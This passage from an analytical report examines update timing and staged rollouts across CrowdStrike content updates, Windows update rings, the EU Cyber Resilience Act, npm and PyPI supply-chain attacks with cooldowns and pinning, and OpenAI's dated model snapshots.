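The judge also let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that she noted Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. This seems plausible, given how readily the file crashed machines. She let Delta pursue part of a third claim, that CrowdStrike had fraudulently promised not to introduce an "unauthorized back door", but dismissed fraud allegations about statements made before the companies' June 2022 contract. Delta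 had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

A ruling at this stage decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. The judge did not find that Delta had opted out of channel files, or that CrowdStrike had offered any way to do so.

Even if Delta wins, it may recover only a small part of its losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told CRN he was confident the contract would cap any remaining liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. Delta's general arguments for damages beyond what the contract allows did not persuade the judge.

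The case still appears to be open. The US government closed its separate investigation into Delta's disruption in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. If Delta wins on trespass, other vendors will have a strong reason to state clearly which updates a customer's settings cover, or to let customers control the rest too.

### Customer control over content

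By 6 August 2024, within weeks of the outage, CrowdStrike had let customers choose where and when to deploy Rapid Response Content and had added stages to its own releases. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a new distribution system that sends content to successive groups of machines, called rings, and a pinning option that holds machines on a particular content version.

Customers now have more detailed settings for content updates than for the sensor itself. CrowdStrike's documentation page *content_update_policy* lists four categories of content: sensor operations, system critical, vulnerability management and rapid response. For each category, a customer can put a group of machines in the early-access ring or the general-availability ring. Machines in the general-availability ring can take new content immediately or wait 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 24, 48 or 72 hours.

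Customers can also pause any category except system-critical content, which they can still delay by up to 72 hours or pin to a fixed version. A pinned category does not update automatically, which seems to reduce the effect of the ban on pausing.

The timeline of 19 July gives a rough test of these settings. The table assumes that CrowdStrike made the file generally available at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, and that the settings applied to it.

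| Customer's setting | When the file would have arrived (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Before 04:09 | Crash |
| General availability, no delay | 04:09 | Crash |
| General availability, 1-hour delay | 05:09 | Crash if online in the last 18 minutes |
| General availability, 2-hour delay | 06:09 | Escape, by 42 minutes |
| General availability, 4 to 72 hours' delay | 08:09 or later | Escape |
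| Paused, or pinned to earlier content | Not until the customer changed the setting | Escape |

A two-hour delay would thus have been enough to protect an individual customer, as long as others took the file first and CrowdStrike reacted as quickly as it did. But if CrowdStrike had needed another hour to find the cause, machines with a two-hour delay would have started crashing too, while those with a four-hour delay would still have been safe.

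The order of the rings could matter more to the fleet than the delays. Suppose 5% of machines are in early access, 55% are in the general ring with no delay, 15% wait an hour and 25% wait at least two hours. If CrowdStrike sent the file to both rings at the same time and withdrew it after 78 minutes, the customers' delays would reduce the exposed share from 100% to at most 75%. If it sent the file to early access first and noticed the crashes before sending it to the general ring, the exposed share would be at most 5%, even if no customer had chosen a delay.

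The early group could have been very small in this case. The rare fault in the worked model needed about 14,300 early machines to show up within a week. But the July file crashed machines so readily that a few hundred would probably have revealed the problem within minutes, provided that CrowdStrike was watching for crashes and waited before releasing the file more widely.

Customers' delays matter more if CrowdStrike moves a file from one ring to the next too quickly, or if a fault appears only on machines unlike those in early access. But the longest delay is 72 hours, so a customer would need to pause or pin content to avoid a fault that takes a week to appear.

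Pinning content would not have removed the defect from the sensor. A machine pinned to the content of 18 July would have avoided the crash on 19 July, but it could have crashed later if the customer lifted the pin and took another file that used the 21st field, so it needed the sensor hotfix as well. CrowdStrike has also changed the Content Validator to allow only a wildcard in that field.

However, a customer who delays new rules by 72 hours may go three days without a rule that detects a method attackers are already using. CrowdStrike's documentation includes a sample "conservative" policy for critical systems, which delays sensor operations by 72 hours, system-critical content by 48 and vulnerability management by 24, but doesn't delay rapid response content. This policy would not have protected a customer from the 19 July crash if the file had counted as rapid response content.

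It is unclear whether a file like that one would count as rapid response content today. CrowdStrike called it Rapid Response Content in 2024, and it contained rules for detecting suspicious behaviour. But the documentation describes that category as content for "allow/block listing", which normally means lists of things to permit or forbid. Macnica reports that in October 2025 CrowdStrike merged behavioural rules and these lists into a single category in one of its notification tools, and that it had stopped sending notifications about the behavioural rules. If such rules now fall under system-critical content, the sample policy would have held the file back for 48 hours, but customers could not have paused it.

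CrowdStrike says another new feature lets the sensor detect that a machine is crashing repeatedly and switch it into a safe mode without human help. This wouldn't have reduced the share of machines exposed on 19 July, because a machine has to crash before the feature acts. But if it had worked as intended, it might have spared many customers the manual repairs that kept their machines offline for days.

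The protection the new settings give the fleet depends on how many customers use them and for which categories, and *One Year Later* gives no figures for either. Many customers may keep the policy they start with, as the Mount Holyoke guide recommends for sensor releases. If most customers take new content without delay, the fleet still depends mainly on CrowdStrike to catch a bad file in its own tests or in the early-access ring.

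## Windows update deferral in enterprises

Businesses could delay Windows updates long before CrowdStrike let its customers delay content updates. Microsoft's timing policies work on every version of Windows since 1511, which came out in November 2015. They also cover Office and other Microsoft products if an organisation chooses to update those through the same system.

### How an organisation sets its timing

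Microsoft usually publishes a quality update on the second Tuesday of each month. These updates are cumulative, so a PC that skips one gets its fixes with the next. A feature update comes about once a year and moves the PC to a new version of Windows, such as 25H2 (second half of 2025).

Administrators can defer quality updates for up to 30 days and feature updates for up to 365. After the deferral period ends, a PC may still go without the update for a while because users can put off the restart. Administrators can add a deadline of 2 to 30 days, after which the PC installs the update automatically, and a grace period of up to seven days before it forces a restart. According to Microsoft's *Update rings policy settings*, the deadline starts running when the PC first finds the update, so a laptop that is off for the first week starts its count a week late. Microsoft's *Policies for update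 compliance, activity, and user experience* recommends a deadline of three days for quality updates and seven for feature updates.

If something goes wrong, administrators can also pause updates for up to 35 days, but after that they can't pause them again until the PC has checked for updates. If they pause every PC on the same day and let the pause run out, all the PCs will resume checking on the same day.

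Microsoft describes a separate policy that locks PCs to a named feature version, such as 24H2. The PCs still receive monthly quality updates for that version. The lock lasts only until Microsoft stops servicing the version, according to *Windows Updates Policy*, a manual from SOTI, which sells device management software.

Spreading PCs over several feature versions gives less protection than it may seem to. Microsoft's *September 22, 2026—KB5124010 (OS Builds 26200.9550 and 26100.9550) Preview* (2026) describes a single update package for both 24H2 and 25H2. The newest version, 26H2, shares known issues with both, including trouble with USB audio and with signing in to company networks, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 26H2 Known Issues* (2026). In the worked model's terms, β between these versions is probably close to 1.

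Most of the useful variety in update timing comes from putting PCs in rings with different deferrals. One Microsoft example has four rings, called Test, First, Fast and Broad, that defer quality updates by 0, 1, 6 and 9 days. Another Microsoft example has five rings that defer quality updates by 0, 2, 4, 7 and 10 days, with the longest delay for critical devices. These five rings defer feature updates by between 0 and 90 days.

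These examples spread updates well within one organisation, but less well across the whole Windows fleet. If thousands of companies copy the four-ring example, all their Broad rings get each update on the same Thursday, nine days after its release.

### One update, three rings

Suppose a company has 10,000 PCs. It puts 500 in a Test ring with no deferral, 2,500 in an Early ring with a seven-day deferral and 7,000 in a Broad ring with a 14-day deferral. All three rings have a three-day deadline. Microsoft releases an update on Tuesday 8 September 2026.

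By default, a PC checks for updates every 22 hours, according to Microsoft's *Deploy an expedited quality update using Windows Autopatch*. A PC in daily use will therefore find the update within a day of the offer and reach its deadline by Saturday. The assumption here is that half of each ring installs the update on the day of the offer, 95% have installed it by Sunday, and the other 5% stay switched off.

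| End of day | Test | Early | Broad | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 September | 250 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Sunday 13 September | 475 | 0 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Tuesday 15 September | 475 | 1,250 | 0 | 17.3% |
| Sunday 20 September | 475 | 2,375 | 0 | 28.5% |
| Tuesday 22 September | 475 | 2,375 | 3,500 | 63.5% |
| Sunday 27 September | 475 | 2,375 | 6,650 | 95% |

Adoption climbs for a few days after each of three Tuesdays and is flat in between, with by far the largest rise after the third. If the company discovers a fault and stops the update in the first week, less than 5% of its PCs are exposed. That share rises to as much as 28.5% in the second week and to nearly all of its PCs by the end of the third.

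The mix of versions doesn't last long. The company has 1.7 effective versions on 20 September but only 1.1 a week later, and the number stays near 1.1 until the update on 13 October. Rings like these help against faults that show up quickly but do very little against a latent fault, because on most days of the month almost every PC runs the same version.

Real companies are often slower than this. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute (2020), in the fifth volume of *Prioritization to Prediction*, found that organisations took about 36 days to fix half of the vulnerabilities on their Windows machines, and 369 days for network appliances. These figures are several years old and include both badly managed machines and machines whose owners had chosen to wait.

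Microsoft's own target is much faster. Its Windows Autopatch service, which runs update rings for business customers, aims to have at least 95% of eligible devices on the latest quality update within a set time. Microsoft's *Windows quality updates* gives that time as the deferral plus the deadline plus five days for reporting. The target time is 12 days for a PC with a five-day deferral and a two-day deadline, and would be 22 days for one in the Broad ring above.

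Hotpatching installs security fixes without a restart, so PCs within a deployment ring should update closer together, leaving less time to stop a bad update partway through the ring. Microsoft made it the default in Windows Autopatch from May 2026 for eligible devices without a quality update policy of their own, and said it could help organisations reach 90% compliance in half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft flips Windows Autopatch to default hotpatch security updates*. Existing deferrals stay in force, so the gaps between rings remain.

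### Faulty updates in 2025 and 2026

One of several faults in the Windows update of 8 September 2026 affected Remote Desktop Services, which let people work on a distant computer. Connections dropped after a few minutes, and some servers hung while users were signing in. The German blogger moinmoin (2026) reports in *Probleme mit den Remotedesktopdiensten (RDS) nach dem September-Update mit Workaround* that Microsoft confirmed the fault on 11 September for all versions of Windows 10, Windows 11 and Windows Server. Deferring the monthly update therefore protected organisations from this fault, but locking PCs to an older feature version did not.

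Microsoft released a fix on 14 September, outside the monthly schedule. According to Microsoft's *Windows message center*, the fix also addressed two other faults: shared folders had disappeared from some Linux virtual machines, and some USB audio devices had failed.

In the example company, only the Test ring would have had the faulty update by then. But the other rings were not yet safe, because the fix went out "in accordance with configured policies", which include deferral. If Windows Update counts the deferral separately for each update, the rings get these offers:

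| Ring | Faulty update of 8 September | Fix of 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Test (0 days) | 8 September | 14 September |
| Early (7 days) | 15 September | 21 September |
| Broad (14 days) | 22 September | 28 September |

Without intervention, the Early and Broad rings would each have installed the faulty update after Microsoft had already released a fix, then waited six days for that fix. The deferral gave the company's administrators time to prevent this, but they still had to act, for example by pausing both rings or sending them the fix early. The fix was cumulative, so PCs that had skipped the faulty update could install the fix directly.

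Autopatch automates some of this work. It sends an out-of-band update (one outside the monthly schedule) on the day of release to rings whose deferral period has already passed, and to the other rings on their deferral dates. If those dates are the ones for the original update, the Early ring would have received the fix on 15 September and the Broad ring on 22 September.

Microsoft's *MC1465692* (2026) announced separate approval settings in Autopatch for monthly and out-of-band updates, rolling out from 1 September to 15 October 2026. A company could keep a 14-day deferral for monthly updates and take emergency fixes immediately. But all its rings would then get each emergency fix on the same day, so a faulty fix could affect all of them.

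Microsoft took longer to list another fault in the September update. Some PCs lost their trust relationship with the domain, the system that manages accounts on a company network, and employees could no longer sign in. Born (2026) relayed reports of this on 11 September in *Windows September 2026 Patchday-Nachlese*. Microsoft added the fault to its list on 16 September, according to its *Windows 11, version 26H1 known issues and notifications*. The Early ring would have started installing the update on 15 September.

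The organisations' own settings partly caused the problem. *Windows-Update*, by the Swiss IT company Cyberdine Systems, explains that the update made Windows apply a security setting that had previously had no effect. The feature behind the setting works only with domain controllers (the servers that check sign-ins) running Windows Server 2025. Organisations that had switched the setting on years earlier, perhaps while following a security guide, were suddenly affected. A Test ring would have revealed the problem only if its PCs had that setting too.

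On 25 September Microsoft still had only a workaround for this fault, so a two-week deferral would not have lasted until the fix. It would, however, have given the Broad ring's administrators six days after Microsoft's notice to switch the setting off. The ring's devices would also have gone two weeks without the update's 974 security fixes, a record number according to Harper (2026) in *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos*.

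The Windows update of 12 August 2025 stopped PCs from resetting themselves or reinstalling Windows while keeping personal files, and it stopped administrators from wiping them remotely. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 18 August and released fixes the next day, according to Action1's *Microsoft Windows Emergency / Out-of-Band Update Coverage*. A company with a Test ring of 500 PCs might easily have missed the problem, since few people reset a PC in any given week, and would then have depended on reports from other Microsoft customers.

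The feature version mattered in August 2025. Action1 lists Windows 10 and Windows 11 versions 22H2 and 23H2 as affected, but not 24H2, so companies on the newest version were not affected.

More recently, the update of 10 November 2026 caused problems printing documents with complex formatting, and some PCs failed to install it. Microsoft had confirmed this by 13 November, according to WinFuture's *Microsoft bestätigt* (2026).

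Microsoft acknowledged the Remote Desktop and printing faults within three days of release, the reset fault after six and the domain fault after eight. A seven-day deferral would have delayed installation until after Microsoft had acknowledged every fault except the domain fault, and a ten-day deferral would have covered them all. These are only a few well-publicised cases, though, and faults that take a month to notice are less likely to make the news as update failures.

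### Updates that deferral does not hold back

Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, receives new threat definitions several times a day, and deferring quality updates does not delay them. CrowdStrike's sensor policies had the same gap in 2024. On 13 January 2023, a faulty definition file made Defender delete program shortcuts from Start menus and taskbars in organisations that had turned on a particular rule against malicious Office macros, regardless of a PC's update ring. Administrators have to configure separate settings to stage Defender's updates.

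Microsoft can also change how Windows behaves without installing anything. When it ships a non-security fix, it often leaves the old code in place. If the fix causes trouble, Microsoft can issue a Known Issue Rollback, which switches PCs back to the old code through a setting on its servers. The change usually reaches home PCs within a day, while organisations that manage their own updates may have to install a policy to get it. A rollback normally repairs a fault, but it reaches PCs in every ring at about the same time, even if it is a mistake.

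Organisations have more control over new features. Microsoft turns some on gradually, but PCs under the business update policies don't receive these rollouts by default. Some features that arrive with a monthly update also stay off until the next annual feature update, unless an administrator enables them earlier.

An organisation can choose to expedite an update, normally because attackers are already using a vulnerability. An expedited update overrides deferral, starts downloading without waiting for the next scan, and ignores the organisation's usual restart settings. Microsoft advises against expediting updates every month. If an administrator expedites an update to all rings, the company loses its protection against faults in that update, as customers on all three CrowdStrike policies did with the corrected builds of October 2025.

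New PCs can also bypass the rings by accident. Windows can now install quality updates during a PC's first setup, and Microsoft's *MC1141830* tells administrators to assign a ring to the device if they want their deferrals and pauses to apply during setup. Otherwise, a company that replaces several hundred PCs in the week after a bad update could install that update on every new PC.

Every organisation eventually has to upgrade, because Microsoft stops servicing each version of Windows on a set date. Windows 11 version 24H2 stopped receiving updates on 13 October 2026 for Home and Pro editions, but Enterprise and Education editions have until 12 October 2027. A small firm with Pro licences therefore had to upgrade a year before a large one with Enterprise licences, which spreads the upgrades out somewhat. The risk of simultaneous failure was also fairly small this time, because Microsoft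 recommended moving to 25H2, which already received the same monthly updates as 24H2.

### When the setting itself fails

Upgrades sometimes install even when a customer has set a delay correctly. In early November 2024, administrators found that servers running Windows Server 2022 had automatically upgraded to Windows Server 2025 overnight. Many had no licence for the new version, and some could only go back by restoring a backup.

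Heimdal, a security company whose software installs updates for its customers, estimated that the upgrade had reached about 7% of them before Heimdal blocked it. The company blamed Microsoft for publishing the upgrade under the number of an ordinary security update. Microsoft replied that it had marked the upgrade as optional and that some third-party update tools had not treated it as optional.

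The customer faces the same difficulty under both explanations, because a rule such as "install security updates, but delay upgrades" works only if the vendor labels each update correctly and the management tool reads the label correctly. Microsoft also states in its policy documentation that Windows Server gets no feature updates from Windows Update, so administrators had little reason to think they needed to block them.

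Some companies had used Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing PCs, to keep their machines on Windows 10. From 12 April 2025, a fault in Microsoft's own service caused some of these PCs to receive offers of Windows 11 anyway, and some users accepted. Microsoft attributed the fault to a "latent code issue" and began deploying a fix. It advised administrators to pause feature updates in the meantime, and they had to restore Windows 10 manually on PCs that had already upgraded.

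This kind of failure is a problem for the whole fleet because it affects the customers who chose to wait. The worked model assumes that these customers stay on the old version while others try the new one. If a single management service enforces the wait for many companies, a defect in that service can end the wait for all of them at once, however varied their settings are. In both incidents, only some machines changed version, and the new version worked. The effects would have been much worse if the upgrade had also contained a serious fault.

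### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, will require many vendors of software and connected devices sold in the EU to offer some control over update timing as part of its security requirements. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers' duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026.

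Annex I of the Act requires manufacturers to make it possible to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where applicable, products must install these automatically by default, within an appropriate time. Manufacturers must also give users a clear and easy way to opt out, notify them of available updates and let them postpone updates temporarily. The product's instructions must explain how to turn off automatic installation.

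The Act doesn't specify how long users may postpone an update. Microsoft's limit of 30 days for quality updates would probably qualify as temporary postponement, but so might a limit of three days. The right also belongs to each user separately, and the Act doesn't require vendors to stagger customers' updates.

According to recital 56, the requirement for automatic updates does not cover products whose users would not reasonably expect them, such as those for professional IT networks, especially in critical or industrial settings where an automatic update could disrupt operations. A hospital's network equipment could therefore come with automatic updates switched off. It is less clear how this applies to Windows, which Microsoft sells to both homes and hospitals.

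The Act also requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. That could make deferral less risky, because a customer could install a security fix at once and defer everything else. Microsoft currently puts new features and security fixes in the same monthly update, although it leaves some of the features switched off for businesses. But separating them wouldn't have helped much in September 2026 if the security fixes themselves caused the faults.

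The Act does less for customers who want to stay on an old version for years. A manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version of its software is allowed to fix vulnerabilities only in the latest version, if users of earlier versions can move to it for free and without spending more on their hardware or software. An upgrade that requires a new PC, as the move from Windows 10 to Windows 11 did for many people, would not meet that condition.

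## Software packages: lock files, waiting periods and supply-chain attacks

A Windows PC gets most of its updates from one company, but most applications include code from many unrelated people. Programmers build on packages of reusable code, which anyone can publish in public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). In the GitHub sample used in *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025), the median JavaScript project depended directly on 11 packages, which brought in about 150 more.

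An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a version of the maintainer's package that steals passwords from every machine that installs it. This kind of supply-chain attack is a deliberate fault in a new version. Developers who don't install that version are safe from it, so control over when they update is an important protection.

### Ranges, lock files and waiting periods

A project's list of packages usually gives a range of acceptable versions for each. In npm, *^1.13.6* accepts versions from 1.13.6 up to but not including 2.0.0, while *~1.13.4* stops before 1.14.0. npm normally installs the newest version that fits, so two people who install the same project a week apart can get different code.

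A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, including the indirect ones. New releases have no effect until someone regenerates the file. A good lock file also stores a hash of each package, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, which reveals whether anyone has changed the code under an old version number. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that a bare list of version numbers isn't a lock file, because it lacks these hashes. PyPI now also rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to Willison (2026).

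When someone regenerates the lock file, a waiting period, or cooldown, makes the tool ignore any release younger than a set age. With a seven-day cooldown, an install on 10 March would use nothing published after 3 March.

Few tools had this feature before the second half of 2025. The table draws on *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), a tool survey that its author kept updating during the year.

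| Tool | Used for | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm, Yarn | JavaScript | Since September 2025 |
| Bun | JavaScript | Since October 2025 |
| npm | JavaScript | Since February 2026 |
| uv | Python | Relative ages such as "1 week" since December 2025 |
| pip | Python | Fixed dates since January 2026, relative ages since version 26.1 |
| Poetry | Python | Since version 2.4.0 |
| Bundler | Ruby | Since June 2026 |
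| Hex | Elixir | Since version 2.5 |
| Cargo | Rust | Experimental since August 2026 |
| Renovate | Automatic updates, many languages | For years; three days by default for npm in its recommended settings |
| Dependabot | Automatic updates, many languages | Since July 2025; now three days by default |
| Snyk | Automatic updates | Always 21 days |

A built-in waiting period was still under discussion for the Go, PHP and Dart package managers. Their users can set Dependabot or Renovate to delay automatic updates, but a developer who runs the update command by hand still gets the newest release.

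Dependabot skips the waiting period for updates that fix a vulnerability, but only once someone has published a warning about it. If a maintainer releases a fix without announcing the vulnerability, the fix waits like any other update.

### Three hours in March 2026

Axios is an npm package that programs use to send and fetch data over the web. It has more than 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it, according to *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026). In March 2026 an attacker posing as a company founder invited axios's lead maintainer to a video meeting. A message in the meeting said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date, and the "update" gave the attacker control of the machine.

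*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the maintainer's timeline. The attacker published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and 0.30.4 at about 01:00. Both versions installed a program that let the attacker control the victim's computer remotely. npm removed them at 03:15, so 1.14.1 was available for 2 hours and 54 minutes.

For a project that used axios directly, the result of a new install during that time depended on its settings:

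| Project's setting | Version installed |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.30.3 | 0.30.3, safe |
| *~1.13.4* | A 1.13 version, safe |
| *^1.13.6* or *~1.14.0* | 1.14.1, malicious |
| *^0.30.0* | 0.30.4, malicious |
| Any of these ranges, with an older lock file that the install followed | The locked version, safe |
| Any of these ranges, with a one-day cooldown | An older version, safe |

At its usual rate, axios would have been downloaded about 1.7 million times in those three hours, but that figure includes every version. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* reports that the malicious code ran in 3% of affected environments.

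OpenAI was among the victims because a build script it used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), this happened because the script used a floating tag and set no minimum age for new packages. A floating tag is a version label that can move to new code, much as a model alias can move to a new model.

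The script had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI. The company thought the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate but replaced it anyway. On 10 April it announced that older versions of its Mac apps would lose support on 8 May and might stop working. Because one script used a floating tag, OpenAI told all its Mac users to update within four weeks, including any who had deliberately stayed on an older version.

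OpenAI then began adding waiting periods across the company in stages. In May, malicious versions of another group of npm packages, TanStack, reached two employees' devices that didn't have the new settings yet, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI had to replace its certificates again and gave Mac users a new deadline of 12 June.

Better install counts are available for an attack on PyPI earlier that March, which involved LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs call AI models from many providers. Malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute and estimated that 40% to 50% of all installs were fetching the latest version, and were therefore exposed. A company that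 had pinned its AI model to a dated snapshot could still have had its passwords stolen through the package it used to call the model.

The exposed share was lower in the September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and other npm packages. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* found that 99% of cloud environments contained at least one of the targeted packages, and that the malicious code reached at least 10% of environments in the two hours it was available.

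Even a one-day wait would have outlasted all of these npm and PyPI attacks whose duration is known. A few hours might not be enough. The code editor Visual Studio Code now delays automatic updates of many extensions by two hours, but the malicious versions of axios and LiteLLM were each available for longer than that.

### When pinning backfires

A project that pinned axios to an exact version could still have received the malicious release if another of its packages accepted a range of axios versions. A study by He and colleagues measured how much this limits the value of pinning. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects as they stood in September 2022 and made a copy of each with all its direct dependencies pinned. They then reconstructed what npm would have installed for the originals and the copies on five dates over the following year.

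For each date, the study counted floating links, the places where a project or package accepts a range of versions of another package. Each link can let in a malicious release automatically. The average project had 432 floating links without pinning and 428 with it. Pinning made little difference because most links are between other people's packages, whose version ranges the project doesn't control.

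Pinning also raised the average number of packages with known vulnerabilities from 2.1 to 2.7, and the number of outdated direct packages from 6.0 to 8.8. These figures assume that nobody updates the pinned versions during the year, so a team that reviews its pins every month would do better.

The effect depended on how many packages the project used in total:

change in ln(floating links + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(number of packages)

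By this formula, pinning reduces the number of floating links by about 23% in a project with 20 packages and 9% in one with 150, but increases it by about 13% in one with 2,000. The break-even point is 498 packages, according to He and colleagues, and 26% of the GitHub projects had more than that.

Pinning can add links because npm can install two versions of the same package when requirements conflict. Suppose an application uses a calendar package and an email package, and both need a date package. If the application accepts new versions of both, npm can usually find one version of the date package that works for both. If the application pins an old calendar version that only works with version 1 of the date package, while the email package needs version 2, npm installs both versions of the date package. Each may bring in further packages with their own version ranges, giving attackers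 more ways in. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so pinning there is more likely to cause an installation conflict than to add floating links.

The paper's title applies to pinning direct packages, not to lock files. The paper recommends that applications use lock files, and 44% of the GitHub projects did. But someone who publishes a package on npm can't pass its lock file on to the projects that use it, so every application needs its own.

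In one simulation, the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned all their direct dependencies and checked each update before accepting it. This reduced the average spread of an attack on a major npm package by 30%. The reduction would be 76% if npm let those maintainers pass on their whole set of pinned versions. Both figures are optimistic, because the simulation assumes that the maintainers spot every malicious update and approve every safe one immediately.

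Counting floating links measures how many routes attackers could use, but not how often they succeed. The simulation of the 100 packages assumed that malicious packages take a long time to remove, citing an earlier study's average of 209 days. When an attack lasts three hours, a project's risk depends more on whether anyone runs a new install during that time. A cooldown addresses that risk directly, including for indirect packages in tools such as pnpm and Bundler.

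### The xz backdoor

In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight were discovered in less than a week. A seven-day cooldown would have stopped these from reaching most users, according to *Package managers need to cool down*. Willison (2025) quotes Woodruff as calling cooldowns "empirically effective", though not against every attacker.

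Ten attacks is a small sample, and it includes only attacks that someone discovered. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025), a critical reply, accepts Woodruff's claim that cooldowns are easy, but not that they are free or incredibly effective.

The backdoor in xz, a compression program included in almost every Linux system, shows that a short waiting period can miss an attack. Someone spent about two years earning the trust of xz's maintainer, became a maintainer too, and hid the backdoor in versions 5.6.0 (released 24 February 2024) and 5.6.1 (9 March). On affected systems, the backdoor let the attacker run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines.

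CloudSEK's *The Scanner Was the Weapon* recounts that Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed SSH behaving oddly on 28 March while running an unrelated performance test on his own computer. He published his findings the next day, when version 5.6.0 was 34 days old and 5.6.1 was 20 days old. A seven-day cooldown would have admitted both versions. A 30-day cooldown would have blocked 5.6.1 but admitted 5.6.0 on 25 March, four days before Freund's disclosure.

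Much longer delays did protect against the xz backdoor. Linux distributions collect thousands of programs and decide when to adopt new versions of each. Fast-moving distributions such as Fedora Rawhide, openSUSE Tumbleweed and Kali Linux had already shipped the backdoored xz. Debian stable, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and the released versions of Ubuntu, which run on many more servers, still had older versions.

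The backdoor reached Debian's testing branch but not its stable branch, which receives new versions much later. New versions enter the unstable branch first and move to testing after two to ten days if no problem appears. They reach stable only through a separate release process that usually takes many months.

Users of the slow distributions were protected partly because Freund, who ran Debian unstable, had installed the new version early and investigated a small oddity. If nobody had noticed the backdoor, the slow distributions would probably have adopted it in later releases, and it would have become a latent fault in most of the world's Linux servers.

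### If everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait to update are using everyone else as unpaid testers, because they avoid attacks when others get hacked first and raise the alarm. If everyone waited, nobody would provide that early warning, much as in the worked model, where identical deferrals only delayed the failure.

Defenders of cooldowns reply that security companies scan new releases without using them in production, so they can find an attack even if no ordinary user has installed the release. In *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, a forum discussion, one commenter imagines a registry that shows each new release only to scanners until they approve it.

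The defenders are right about attacks like the one on axios. Outsiders detected that attack about 40 minutes after it began, and an employee of the security company StepSecurity was among those who reported it. Version 1.14.1 had the same source code as 1.14.0 but listed a new package that axios never used. npm's public records also showed that someone had published 1.14.1 directly from a personal account, bypassing the project's usual automated process, and that the maintainer's email address had changed. A scanner could have found all these signs even if every axios user had been waiting. A wait also gives maintainers time to notice a release they didn't make.

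The free-rider objection is stronger for faults that appear only in use. Freund found the xz backdoor by running it. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, the LiteLLM attack came to light because a bug in the malware crashed machines that had installed it. Scanners might otherwise have caught it a little later. Most ordinary bugs also appear only in use. If a new version of a date package miscalculates leap years, for example, a malware scanner is unlikely to flag it.

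Defenders can also answer that people wait for different lengths of time, so some will always install a new release before others. This argument holds for popular packages. If 90% of LiteLLM's installs waited a week, the other 10% would still be about 10,000 installs an hour. But at the same rate, a package with 500 installs a week would have only 50 early ones, and many of those might be automated builds that nobody watches closely.

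Many projects also choose the same waiting time. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had set a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Of the settings that included a general delay, 64% used exactly seven days. Many projects had added a cooldown after warnings from security-checking tools, and zizmor, a popular one, flags anything under seven days by default. Many of the remaining projects will probably wait exactly three days, which is Dependabot's new default.

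The free-rider essay proposes replacing individual cooldowns with an upload queue, in which the registry holds every release for a few days before anyone can install it. This would protect developers who never change their settings and give scanners and maintainers as much time to react as cooldowns do. But everyone would then get the release at once, so a queue would not catch faults that only users can find. To limit those faults, the registry would need to release new versions in stages, as the title of the forum discussion proposes, or some users would have to volunteer to install them first.

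Attackers can also adapt to waiting periods. The person who proposed phased rollouts drafted an argument that waiting periods would favour attacks like xz, but left it out. An attacker who knows that most projects wait three or seven days can write code that does nothing for its first two weeks. Scanning the code may still reveal the attack, but early users would see no symptoms, and the projects that waited would also be running the code by the time it acted.

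## OpenAI's dated snapshots and their shutdown dates

A developer can keep a copy of a pinned software package and run it indefinitely, but a pinned OpenAI model runs on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI decides when to shut it down. Pinning can therefore keep a customer off a bad new version for a year or two, but every customer still on the old version loses it on the same day.

### What a request names

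A request for GPT-5 can name either the snapshot *gpt-5-2025-08-07* or the alias *gpt-5*, which points to the same snapshot. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, a snapshot lets customers "lock in a specific version of the model", but OpenAI makes no such promise about aliases.

OpenAI released new snapshots of four small audio models on 15 December 2025 and moved the models' aliases to them on 13 January 2026, according to its changelog. Customers using the aliases all got the new versions 29 days after release, as if they had set the same deferral. Developers who had called the new snapshots by their dated names in December tried them first. The changelog also gave the names of the old snapshots for anyone who still needed them.

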